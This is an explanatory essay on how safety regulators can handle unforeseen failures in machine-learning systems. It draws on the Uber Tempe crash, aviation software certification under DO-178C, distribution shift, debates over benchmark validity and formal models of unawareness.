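# Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning: How Safety Regulators Can Examine Failures Nobody Anticipated

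## What is an unknown unknown, and to whom is it unknown?

An unknown unknown is a hazard or cause of failure that the people responsible for a system have not thought of, so they have neither tested for it nor guarded against it. A known unknown is a gap in knowledge that people are aware of and can plan for, such as a car maker's lack of data on how well its cameras work in fog. Engineers, project managers and safety regulators all use both terms. Machine learning has made the distinction more pressing, because a learned program's behaviour comes from its training data and nobody writes out in full what the program will do. A regulator who must approve a self-driving car can check every hazard on the maker's list and still miss one that nobody thought to include.

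An unknown unknown is always unknown to someone in particular. A hazard that one engineer has never thought of may be common knowledge in the next office or among bus drivers.

### The basic terms

A self-driving car on a motorway misclassifies a road sign as a slow vehicle ahead and brakes hard with traffic close behind. The needless braking is the hazard, or potential source of harm. The harm is the injury if the car behind runs into it, and on an empty road there may be none. The road sign is the triggering condition, a circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour in a system working as built. The misread sign comes from FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a shared taxonomy of terms for automated driving.

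Nothing in this car has broken, and its software runs as written. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), an international standard, covers such situations. It deals with risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification left something out or that the system performs less well than its task requires. It also sorts driving scenarios into four areas, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

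Suppose the maker now has the software check each camera detection against radar. False braking becomes rarer. The risk that remains after such measures is called the residual risk. The maker can also narrow the operational design domain, which is the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work, for example only on motorways, below a certain speed and never in snow. To win approval, the maker then assembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for its stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as the core of the United Nations' draft rules on automated driving, which set no single pass mark for performance. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules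 allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

If nobody has imagined a trigger for failure, the maker's estimate of residual risk leaves it out, the limits on use may not exclude it, and the safety case is based on an incomplete list of triggers.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "unknown unknowns" may date back to 1950. A posting to a linguists' mailing list, *unknown unknowns*, quotes a social work journal, apparently from that year, on a field so full of unknowns that they "tend to remain unknown unknowns". The poster could not confirm the date. The phrase took hold in American weapons buying. In 1968 Lieutenant General William Bunker divided the technical problems of complex weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and by 1969 the industry had shortened "unknown unknowns" to "unk-unks".

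The interest at that stage was in money. The same posting cites 1969 Senate hearings on "total package procurement", under which officials had to estimate fixed production prices before the engineering was done. Acquisition Talk's *You can't place a price on an unknown* (2021) reprints a passage that distinguishes, much as later writers do, between the types of unknown that research engineers can plan for from experience and the surprises that always seem to occur as well.

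Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous on 12 February 2002. When a reporter asked about the lack of evidence that Iraq's government was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, Rumsfeld distinguished known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and said the last tend to be the difficult ones. The philosopher Ann Kerwin had already written about all four combinations, including the unknown knowns that Rumsfeld left out, in a 1993 paper on medical ignorance. In *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, the psychologist Michael Smithson presents her account as a two-by-two table.

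### Two tables that look alike

That table is now usually called the Rumsfeld matrix. It describes one knower, who may be a person or a company, and sorts things by whether the knower knows them and whether the knower is aware of that. For the maker of the motorway car, it might look like this.

| | The maker is aware of it | The maker is unaware of it |
|---|---|---|
| **The maker knows** | Known known: the cameras lose range in heavy rain | Unknown known: test drivers always take over at one slip road, and nobody has asked them why |
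| **The maker does not know** | Known unknown: how the cameras perform in fog, with tests planned for the winter | Unknown unknown: a certain size of road sign makes the car brake, and nobody has imagined it |

The unknown known is the hardest category to define. In a 2013 documentary, Rumsfeld gave two incompatible definitions, first as things you think you know but turn out not to, and later as things you know without knowing that you know them. For a single person, the later definition amounts to tacit knowledge. In an organisation, the category is much larger because it includes any knowledge that decision-makers do not use, whether other people hold it or it is tacit.

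Who fills in the table matters too. Smithson separates three roles: the person who is ignorant, the person whose unknowns are in question, and the person making the claim. An outsider can sensibly say that a developer has no idea about road signs, but the developer cannot say this about itself, because naming the gap ends the unawareness. The developer can still say that it has probably missed some hazards, an admission that logicians and economists have tried to model formally, but it cannot give a current example. Smithson advises keeping company with people whose knowledge differs from one's own, and observes that most people instead pick friends who share their blind spots. A regulator that recruits all its reviewers from the industry it oversees seems open to the same problem.

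Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), argue that the engineers, the vehicle and each machine learning model inside it all need their own table. A model trained only on traffic signs cannot detect pedestrians, but the vehicle may carry another model that does. A vehicle may also ignore a pedestrian whom its laser sensor detects and its cameras miss, because its software ranks cameras higher. Madala and Do class this as an unknown known of the vehicle. Applying "know" to a model stretches the word, since a model holds no beliefs about pedestrians and either has or lacks the training to detect them. Separate tables are still useful, because a model may correctly handle an input that no engineer thought of, or fail on an object that all of them did. What a model can recognise is therefore poor evidence of what its makers have foreseen.

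The other table is the Johari window, devised by the American psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham. It was first used in 1955, at a training laboratory on group development, according to the training page *The Johari Window*. It has two parties and crosses what is known to oneself with what is known to others. Bergquist's *The New Johari Window #2* explains that the original panes hold a person's behaviour, feelings and motivation. The table becomes a plan of work if the panes hold facts about a car instead and the two parties are the developer and the regulator.

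| | Known to the developer | Not known to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the regulator** | Open: the cameras lose range in heavy rain. Remedy: limit the use and test the limit | Blind: crash reports from a rival's cars show that a new reflective sign confuses a common sensor. Remedy: outside review |
| **Not known to the regulator** | Hidden: engineers made the software wait a second before emergency braking, to cut false alarms. Remedy: disclosure | Unknown: low sun on wet lane markings looks to the software like a barrier, and nobody has yet seen it happen. Remedy: search |

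The remedies are not interchangeable. A duty to disclose would reveal the braking delay but not the problem with the reflective sign, because the developer doesn't know about it. An outside reviewer can pass on the crash reports but has none about the low sun. Finding that problem takes tests, simulation and close monitoring of cars in service. The new UN rules include measures for more than one of these cases. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists audited safety management, continuous performance monitoring and reporting, and a data recorder in every vehicle.

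Two parties can sometimes discover what is in the unknown pane by sharing what each knows. University of Denver's *Johari Window* (2022), a handout on personal relationships, says that disclosure and feedback enlarge the open pane and also give access to what lies in the unknown one. Something similar can happen with machines. Suppose the developer knows about the one-second delay, and the regulator knows that people on a certain road step out at short notice. Neither has seen a danger, but it becomes fairly obvious once they share this information.

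The two tables use "unknown" differently, though people often treat them as one, probably because both have a corner with that label. The Johari window sorts facts by who has them, not by whether anyone has noticed the gap. If the developer and regulator both lack data on fog and both know it, the answer belongs in the unknown pane, but it is a known unknown to each of them. The reflective sign may be an unknown unknown to the developer even though it is in the regulator's files, which puts it in the blind pane. A hazard is an unknown unknown to both only if neither has conceived of it, and only then is search the sole remedy.

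### Unforeseen harms and unforeseen causes

"Nobody saw it coming" can mean that nobody foresaw the harm, or that nobody foresaw the cause. Chlorofluorocarbons are a case of unforeseen harm. Manufacturers adopted them as refrigerants partly because they don't burn or poison people, and decades later chemists found that they destroy the ozone layer. Hardly anyone had thought a refrigerator could do that kind of damage. The de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, is a case of unforeseen cause. Everyone in the 1950s knew that aeroplanes could crash, but the designers had not anticipated that metal fatigue would bring down the Comet.

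Most engineering cases are like the Comet. The ways a car can hurt people are few and long known, but there is no obvious limit to the chains of events that can lead to those harms. Often each event in the chain is familiar by itself. In a discussion under his essay, Smithson agrees with a commenter that unforeseen relationships between known things are an important class of unknown unknowns. His example is drug interactions, because a trial of one medicine by itself reveals little about how it behaves alongside another.

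An unforeseen cause is easier to guard against than an unforeseen harm, because a safeguard can limit a known harm even when nobody knows what will cause it. A seat belt works the same way whether the driver fell asleep or a wheel came off. Nobody can design such a safeguard against an unforeseen harm, because nobody knows what it should stop. Even against a known harm, a safeguard helps only if the unforeseen cause doesn't disable it too, and it has drawbacks that tempt people to switch it off.

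### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. Uber allowed the system to drive at up to 45 mph, day or night, on mapped urban and rural roads in most weather, so the trip was within its operational design domain. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

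According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds or so, it switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", its label for an unknown object. Each switch discarded the record of where she had been, so the software had to predict her path again. It treated an "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it. It never classified her as a pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because they were concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the permitted braking could no longer prevent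 the crash, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the impact. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which is slightly too strong by the investigators' own account. The software could project a path across the road for someone it had classified as a pedestrian without interruption. But it could not assign the goal of crossing to a person away from a crosswalk, so predicting that person's path across the road depended on a steady classification, which the software never achieved.

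Drivers, Uber and evidently the city all knew that people cross in the middle of the block, so the risk was not an unknown unknown to them. Uber's training course included closed-track drills with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Operators, including the one in the crash, told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the system was driving. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. Four signs on the median forbade crossing there, next to decorative brickwork that looked like a footpath. The NTSB calls the risk "anticipated" and says Uber did not adequately manage it.

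For Uber as a whole, jaywalking was at most an unknown known, because the trainers and drivers knew that people jaywalk but the path prediction did not use that knowledge. It may not even have been that, since the software's designers had presumably seen people jaywalk too. Uber said the human operator would handle emergencies, which suggests that the company accepted the limitation and left the operator to cover it. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

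The combination of weaknesses is more likely to have been unforeseen than any one of them. The classifier kept changing its label for an object, the tracker discarded the object's history, the car delayed before braking, and the operator worked alone with little supervision. Each weakness was known to somebody at Uber, and together they left nothing to stop the car. It is hard to say whether anyone had considered them together. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department at the time, and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads.

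Hitting a pedestrian is a familiar harm, and Volvo builds the model with automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had arranged for this braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a steady walking pace, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but in a closed-track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, the car also either missed the dummy or hit it at a much reduced speed. This protection did not depend on anyone foreseeing how Uber's software would misclassify a woman with a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed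 its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

### The label as an excuse

Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, refused to call the event an accident in a statement attached to the report. Accidents are unforeseeable, he wrote, and this crash was "predictable and avoidable". The same objection applies to the term "unknown unknown". A developer who uses it after a death implies that no reasonable person could have known, when perhaps nobody asked. People have been tempted to use the term this way for as long as it has existed. A contractor who goes over budget, for example, has good reason to blame unk-unks instead of a poor estimate.

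Investigators can also make the opposite error. Smithson cites experiments from the 1970s in which people who had learned how a political event turned out tended to overestimate how likely they had thought that outcome beforehand. Investigators who know how an event ended are open to the same bias, and almost any cause looks foreseeable to them. A fair test therefore relies on evidence from before the event. Landsberg's statistics on where pedestrians die come from a report that appeared six months after the crash, so they are weaker evidence than Uber's training drills, which came from the company itself before the crash.

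Smithson also separates plain unawareness from denial, and suggests checking how receptive people are when someone points out the unknown. Regulators can apply this test to a developer's files. If a test driver reported the problem and the developer did nothing, the developer was aware of it. If nobody reported it, regulators can then establish how much effort it would have taken to find out. In Tempe, it would have taken a conversation between the people who wrote the path prediction and the people who trained the drivers.

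## Why can a learning system not be certified by listing its hazards?

Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, but even a better-run company, with a full list of hazards and somebody in charge of it, might not be safe. Makers of aircraft software already work that way, and airliners have an excellent safety record. However, their method depends on engineers being able to explain what each part of a program is for, and they mostly can't do that with a trained neural network.

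### How airborne software is certified

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the usual process. Engineers list the ways a planned system could cause harm, then change the design to remove or reduce each one. They repeat this several times because a change can introduce new hazards. For example, a fire suppression system may fail. The result is a set of requirements stating what the software must bring about in the world, given certain assumptions about its surroundings. The engineers then write detailed specifications from the requirements, and code from the specifications.

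Engineers then have to show that the specifications capture the requirements and that the code matches the specifications. They also have to show that any code not derived from a requirement does no unacceptable harm, a property that Bloomfield and Rushby call "innocuity". This last check is often needed because engineers install a whole software library when the program needs only part of it, such as the trigonometric functions.

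For airliners, the details are in DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard that American and European regulators apply. The strictest of its five levels, Level A, covers software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that at Level A, engineers must trace each system requirement forward to the code and tests that fulfil it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

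Engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. They write the tests from the requirements, and a tool records which parts of the code the tests reach. If some code never runs, either a requirement is missing or the program does something nobody asked for. Coverage also gives engineers an agreed point at which to stop testing, according to Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*.

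The most demanding measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires engineers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program sounds a warning when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet, this takes three tests: gear up and low, gear down and low, and gear up and high. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination would take 2ⁿ.

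In *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing engineers Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) explain why both kinds of check are necessary. They draw the requirements and the finished program as two overlapping shapes. Tests based on requirements generally find required functions that are missing from the program, while structural coverage generally finds functions in the program that nobody asked for.

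A hazard that nobody has imagined can escape both checks. If no one on the project has thought of volcanic ash, there is no requirement to test and no code to question. Conventional certification therefore relies on the original hazard analysis to anticipate surprises from the outside world, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this analysis is "not an exact science". Certification is better at finding surprises inside the program. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, stresses that engineers must show "no surprises" as well as show that the system works. They are much less able to rule out surprises inside a trained network.

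### A coded rule and a trained classifier

Suppose an aircraft must warn of a vehicle on the runway ahead. In the coded version, an engineer writes a rule that sounds the warning if a radar echo exceeds 0.5 on some scale. Another line, left over from a sales demonstration, silences the warning when a demo switch is on. The tests come from the requirement, so one uses a strong echo and another a weak one. Both pass, but neither turns on the demo switch. The coverage tool flags the leftover line because no test ran it, a reviewer asks which requirement it serves, and the engineer deletes it.

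In the learned version, a camera feeds a network with two units. Training has made one unit respond to vehicle-like outlines and the other to long shadows, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The network adds the two values and reports a vehicle if the total is above 1. The developers took all their pictures in the morning, when every vehicle cast a long shadow.

| Picture | Outline | Shadow | Score | Output |
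|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, vehicle on runway | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Vehicle |
| Morning, clear runway | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | Clear |
| Noon, vehicle on runway | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | Clear (wrong) |

The two morning pictures give full coverage by any simple measure. Each picture runs all of the code and uses both weights, and together the pictures switch each unit on (above 0.5) and off. A reviewer would therefore find no unused part to ask about. The fault is in the weight on shadows, which also contributes to every correct warning in the morning.

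At noon, the outline unit is on and the shadow unit is off. Each unit has been in its current state before, but this combination is new. Two units have four on-off combinations, and an engineer could check them all. Fifty units have 2⁵⁰ combinations, which is more than a quadrillion, although many of them may never occur.

### Why the usual checks stop working

The top-level requirement is the same for both versions, because the crew need the warning however the software produces it. The problem arises in the detailed specifications. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) contrast rules that programmers write down with rules that a training process derives from examples. In the second case, the examples take the place of a specification. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical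 Applications* (2025), this specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of sensor readings. It is also unclear how engineers could write down the rest, since they would have to define, for instance, what makes an image contain a car.

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses the term "semantic gap" for a difference between the function people intended and the one they specified. Ordinary software has such gaps too, but a reviewer can at least read its specification and object to it. In the runway example, the developers never wrote down that vehicles have long shadows, so a reviewer would have had to notice it in the pictures.

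A related problem is that, as Cofer concludes, nothing in a learned component's source code can be traced to design intent. An engineer can trace how the code multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, but the same code could run a network built for a different task, such as recognising cats. The weights determine what the network does, and engineers don't choose them one by one to meet a requirement.

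Researchers have tried to adapt structural coverage by counting the artificial neurons that a set of tests activates, but high coverage is too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of a network's neurons, and reports that errors in unusual cases still turned up after coverage was complete. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reviews finer measures, including a version of modified condition/decision coverage. That version might have caught the shadow problem, because it makes testers look for the separate effect of each unit. But *NPC* (2022) cites studies that found no correlation between structural coverage of networks and success in finding defects. This is perhaps unsurprising, since neurons have no individual requirements, so an inactive one does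 not point to a missing requirement in the way that an unused line of code does.

Listing the ways a learned component can fail is also hard. An engineer can say that a hydraulic pump may leak, jam or lose pressure, and work out what each failure would do to the aircraft. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a 2021 NASA presentation by Brat on European proposals for machine learning in aviation, listed two questions his group had yet to work on: what characterises a machine learning failure, and how to represent one. "The network gives a wrong answer" is a failure mode, but naming it doesn't help anyone work out when it will happen.

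Cofer returned to the problem in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* (2022), a talk at the High Confidence Software and Systems Conference. In conventional software, unintended behaviour can be traced to something identifiable, such as particular lines of code. In a trained network, it may come from the data, and an input unlike any in training may produce a new pattern of activations and a dangerous output. European regulators have responded by asking for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data and the training process.

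### Where a complete specification exists

Some networks may still be certifiable. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies collision avoidance, where engineers can write down the right answer for every case on a grid. The planned ACAS X system uses tables of situations and their best responses to advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Even a heavily reduced table takes up more than 2 GB, while a recent flight computer has 512 MB of memory.

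A neural network can store most of such a table in much less space. Christensen and colleagues used simplified, open-source versions of the system, in which a network can be checked against every entry. The better networks matched at least 97% of the entries. A small correction table holds the rest, so the combined system gives the right answer for every entry. For horizontal manoeuvres, it takes up almost a thousand times less space than the original table.

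The guarantee is exact, but it applies only to points on the grid, so behaviour between them needs a further argument. The original table may also be wrong about something its designers didn't foresee, in which case the network will reproduce the mistake. The method also requires a table to begin with, and nobody has one that lists every possible picture of a runway with the correct answer for each.

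Mathematical proof is another option for small networks. Christensen and colleagues describe Reluplex, a program that researchers used to prove ten safety properties of early collision-avoidance networks. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit for such methods at a few thousand neurons. For less critical uses, conventional assurance may be enough. Developers have shown that it can accommodate machine learning up to Level C, the middle of the five levels, in selected cases such as reading runway signs. So the claim that a learning system cannot be certified by listing its hazards is strongest for large networks that interpret the outside world and whose mistakes can be fatal.

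### When the data change

Even a thorough set of tests only shows how a model performs on data like the test data. The data a model is used on may differ from the data it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. The National Academies report gives three causes. The training data may leave out some of the conditions in which the system is meant to work, the data may come from a simulation that differs from reality, or the mix of cases may change. A change in the mix matters because training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so errors increase when the rare cases become common. For example, a model trained on scans from a university hospital may do worse at a hospital that treats many veterans, even if its training data included some veterans.

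Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace trained a network to steer a taxiing aircraft, using only morning images for training, then ran it at four in the afternoon to provoke unsafe behaviour. Time of day was a known unknown for them, since they chose to vary it. A developer who hadn't thought of it could have tested on thousands more morning images without learning anything about how the network would behave in the afternoon.

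Careless testing can make a model look better than it is. Brat's group at NASA worked with images taken from video, in which neighbouring frames are almost identical. If these frames are split between the training and test sets, the model is tested on images very close to ones it was trained on, and its score is much too high. The researchers therefore assigned whole blocks of video to one set or the other and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks. They also made a series of test sets progressively less like the training data, to see how far from that data a network could safely be used. This is an improvement, but somebody still has to decide how the test sets should differ from the training data.

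*Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, concerns failures in which a system's behavior has changed but its data still look normal. The paper uses "unknown unknowns" only for these cases, a much narrower meaning than usual. A check for distribution shift can miss such failures, so a regulator can't treat it as a check for everything unforeseen.

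### When the model changes

Developers can retrain a system to handle new conditions. The National Academies report argues that they have to, because new kinds of vehicle, object and disease keep appearing even within the conditions the system was built for. But evidence gathered before retraining may not hold for the retrained system.

Suppose the developers of the runway classifier add noon pictures and retrain it. The new network ignores shadows, doubles the outline value and subtracts 1. The vehicle at noon now scores 0.6, so the network detects it. But the network now misses a morning vehicle with a faint outline of 0.4 and a shadow of 0.9. The old network scored that vehicle 0.3 and detected it, while the new one scores it −0.2 and reports a clear runway. Anyone who relied on the old morning tests would overlook this failure.

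Aviation already has rules for changes to software tools used in certification. Under the standard DO-330, Zietsman explains, a changed tool has to qualify again, and engineers analyse the change to decide which earlier evidence still applies. If only the tool's operating environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. With ordinary code, engineers can often confine a change to one module and reuse the evidence for the others. Retraining a model can alter every weight at once, so there may be no unchanged part whose evidence they can reuse.

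One way to avoid the problem is to stop the learning before approval. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other organisations, covers only systems that finish learning before they enter service. The engineers considered this a reasonable first step. This approach excludes systems that keep learning in use, and a frozen model will still become outdated.

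In *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) interviewed five people who deal with risk in AI, including a policy expert who had worked for the UK medical devices regulator. He described a gap between the pace of software development and that of regulation, which he thought was "not ideal for continuous learning products". A developer can agree certain types of change with the regulator in advance, but Crabtree and colleagues point out that many small permitted changes could add up to a substantial change that would have needed its own approval.

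### The engineers who signed

In the same interviews, a cyber-security expert at a large electronics company described a more basic problem. He had interviewed the safety engineers who had to sign off a car braking system and would have to answer for it in court after an accident. They told him, "There is no machine learning on my vehicle," but the system had between 18 and 23 sensors, all of which used machine learning.

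This is weak evidence. Crabtree and colleagues heard the story from one person, who was reporting what others had told him, and the paper doesn't give the number of engineers or name the manufacturer. That is not enough to conclude that car makers in general don't know what is in their brakes. But the story is plausible, because manufacturers buy many of their parts from suppliers, and a sensor may arrive with its software already installed.

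If the account is right, the machine learning was an unknown known, since whoever built the sensors presumably knew about it. The engineers could not have listed hazards from training data or distribution shift for a component that, as far as they knew, didn't learn. Asking the suppliers might have helped them, though a better theory of neural networks wouldn't have. An outside reviewer might not have asked either. A research director at a medical device company told the interviewers that approval bodies check the development process but in practice don't read the source code, because they lack the expertise.

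### Does a safety test need a causal theory?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a regulatory test is useful only with a causal theory that links its results to later performance, and that deep learning has no such theory. This more general argument would apply even if every engineer knew exactly where the machine learning was.

Their main example is the crash test. American regulators mostly test cars at 35 mph. By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, so a slower crash, which involves less deceleration, also involves less force. A car that protects its passengers at 35 mph should therefore also protect them at 20 mph, although nobody has tested it at that speed. Drug trials are similar. If the right dose is a fixed amount per kilogram of body weight, results from patients of a certain weight are a guide to future patients of similar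 weight.

A deep learning model can use any correlation in its training data that improves its score. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests, and a regulator who tests it with three dangerous requests and three safe ones. The word "help" appears in all the dangerous requests and none of the safe ones. A toy that refuses any request containing "help" would pass, then answer a child who asks for "instructions for building a bomb". The word "bomb" also separates the two groups, so a toy that looked only for that word would pass too, but miss questions about poison. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently know whether a test of this kind predicts future behaviour, however large it is. They would require human oversight for high-risk uses and warning labels for the rest.

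The crash test is a weaker example than it looks. Regulators can use Newton's law to extend a result from one speed to another, but not from a frontal crash to a side impact, or from a new seat belt to a worn one. They have to think of those cases separately. The theory doesn't help with unknown unknowns because it covers only the differences that somebody has already identified as important.

Medicine is a harder case for the argument, because drug trials often work without a known mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it acts. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that causal theories are imperfect and that drugs have unexplained side effects. They reply that scientists can correct a theory of drugs when something goes wrong, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct.

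That answer leaves out the main reason a trial is convincing, which is that researchers assign patients to the drug or the comparison group at random. A large enough difference between the groups is then good evidence that the drug caused it, whatever the mechanism. The dosing formula matters much less. Similarly, a regulator who drew a large random sample of the requests that children really make could estimate how often the toy fails on such requests without knowing how it works. "However large it is" is therefore too strong. Stanovsky and colleagues object that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will fit it to the test, but a regulator can largely avoid this by drawing a fresh sample each time.

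Sampling still has serious limits. Regulators can learn little from a sample about failures too rare to appear in it, and they can use it to predict the future only if the future resembles it. A developer may update a chatbot every month, whereas a drug stays the same from year to year. Some users also deliberately look for the requests a chatbot handles worst, and a random sample of ordinary use will not represent them. Without some understanding of how the model works, a regulator has little basis for judging which changes matter.

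Interpretability research, which studies why a model gives the answers it does, can supply some of that understanding. The National Academies report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Once researchers know this, they can predict that the system will have trouble with a bear on grass. Deep learning therefore does have some causal links between the inside of a model and its future performance. But finding one false cue doesn't show that there are no others, and Stanovsky and colleagues are right that this falls well short of a guarantee.

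The National Academies report also identifies the assumption that a model that answers correctly on two similar inputs should also answer correctly on those in between. Developers rely on this assumption, roughly as crash testers rely on Newton's law, whenever they test a sample of cases and trust the model with the rest. It often holds, but people can deliberately make it fail with tiny changes to an image. According to the report, the best models had not got much above 70% accuracy on one well-established benchmark of such attacks.

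Bloomfield and Rushby agree with much of the pessimism. They hold that assurance requires near-complete understanding of critical components and that this is infeasible for machine learning. They propose relying on the network as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler "guards" that engineers can certify in the usual way. For a taxiing aircraft, a guard might use satellite positioning to check that the aircraft is still near the centreline and stop it if not. Engineers can explain why that works, so they have the kind of theory that Stanovsky and colleagues ask for when they test the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that cars are harder to protect this way. A guard meant to stop a car from hitting a pedestrian must first detect the pedestrian, which is difficult without another trained network.

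## Can anyone reason about a possibility they have not conceived?

An engineer designing a guard for a taxiing aircraft must decide how much protection is enough. The usual method is to list what could happen, estimate how likely and how bad each one would be, and pick the design with the best average result. This doesn't work for a possibility missing from the list. The engineer may still suspect that something is missing, but economists and philosophers disagree about what anyone can do with that suspicion.

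### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. A champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting faces a risk, and can treat the loss as a cost. Someone launching the first product of its kind faces uncertainty, because there is no record of similar launches from which to estimate the odds.

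In both cases, people can name what they are unsure about. The person with the new product can write "nobody buys it" on a list of possibilities and leave the probability blank. But someone who has never thought of a possibility can't list it at all. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) separate such cases from ordinary uncertainty because people can't judge the probability of something they have never imagined.

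The omission is easy to miss because the probabilities on a list must add up to 1. Suppose a car maker lists two possible causes of its next dangerous failure, glare with a probability of 0.6 and worn lane markings with a probability of 0.4. It has then given every other cause a probability of zero, without anyone deciding to. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, can't correct this, because it multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero.

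People may fail to consider a possibility because they lack the concept, as when early industrialists built coal-fired factories with no idea of a global greenhouse effect. They may also forget something familiar, such as the effect of a new job on their health. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on the philosophy of decision-making, counts both as "limited awareness", because in both cases the person can't take the possibility into account when deciding. A checklist may remind the job-seeker to consider health, but nobody could have put the greenhouse effect on a checklist for the early industrialists.

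### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists and logicians formally define a person as unaware of an event if they don't know that it has happened and don't know that they don't know. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who plans a house without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid his driveway. He doesn't know about the problem, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know.

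The standard model of knowledge starts with a set of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event is a set of states. A person knows that an event has happened if it is true in every state they still consider possible. Dekel and colleagues use a story about Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson to show how this model might represent unawareness. If a man breaks in at night, the dog barks and Watson realises there is a man. If a dog breaks in, the cat howls and Watson realises there is a dog. If nobody breaks in, the house is silent. Holmes would infer from the silence that there was no intruder, but Watson doesn't notice that it means anything, so he still considers all three states possible.

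On the silent night, Watson doesn't know that a man has broken in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he hasn't ruled out the state in which the dog barks and he does know. He therefore fits the definition of being unaware of the burglar.

The model gives an implausible answer when we ask whether Watson is aware of his own unawareness. In this model, "Watson is unaware of the burglar" is true only on the silent night, so it is the same event as "nobody has broken in". Watson is aware of that event by the model's test, since he always knows that he doesn't know it. The model therefore makes him aware of exactly which possibility he has overlooked. A person can sensibly think "I have probably missed something", but not "I have missed the burglar".

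Dekel and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They place three conditions on unawareness:

- A person who is unaware of an event doesn't know it has happened, and doesn't know that they don't know.
- Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular event.
- A person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They then add a common assumption, called necessitation, that people know everything that is true in all states, such as "it will rain or it won't". It follows that nobody is ever unaware of anything.

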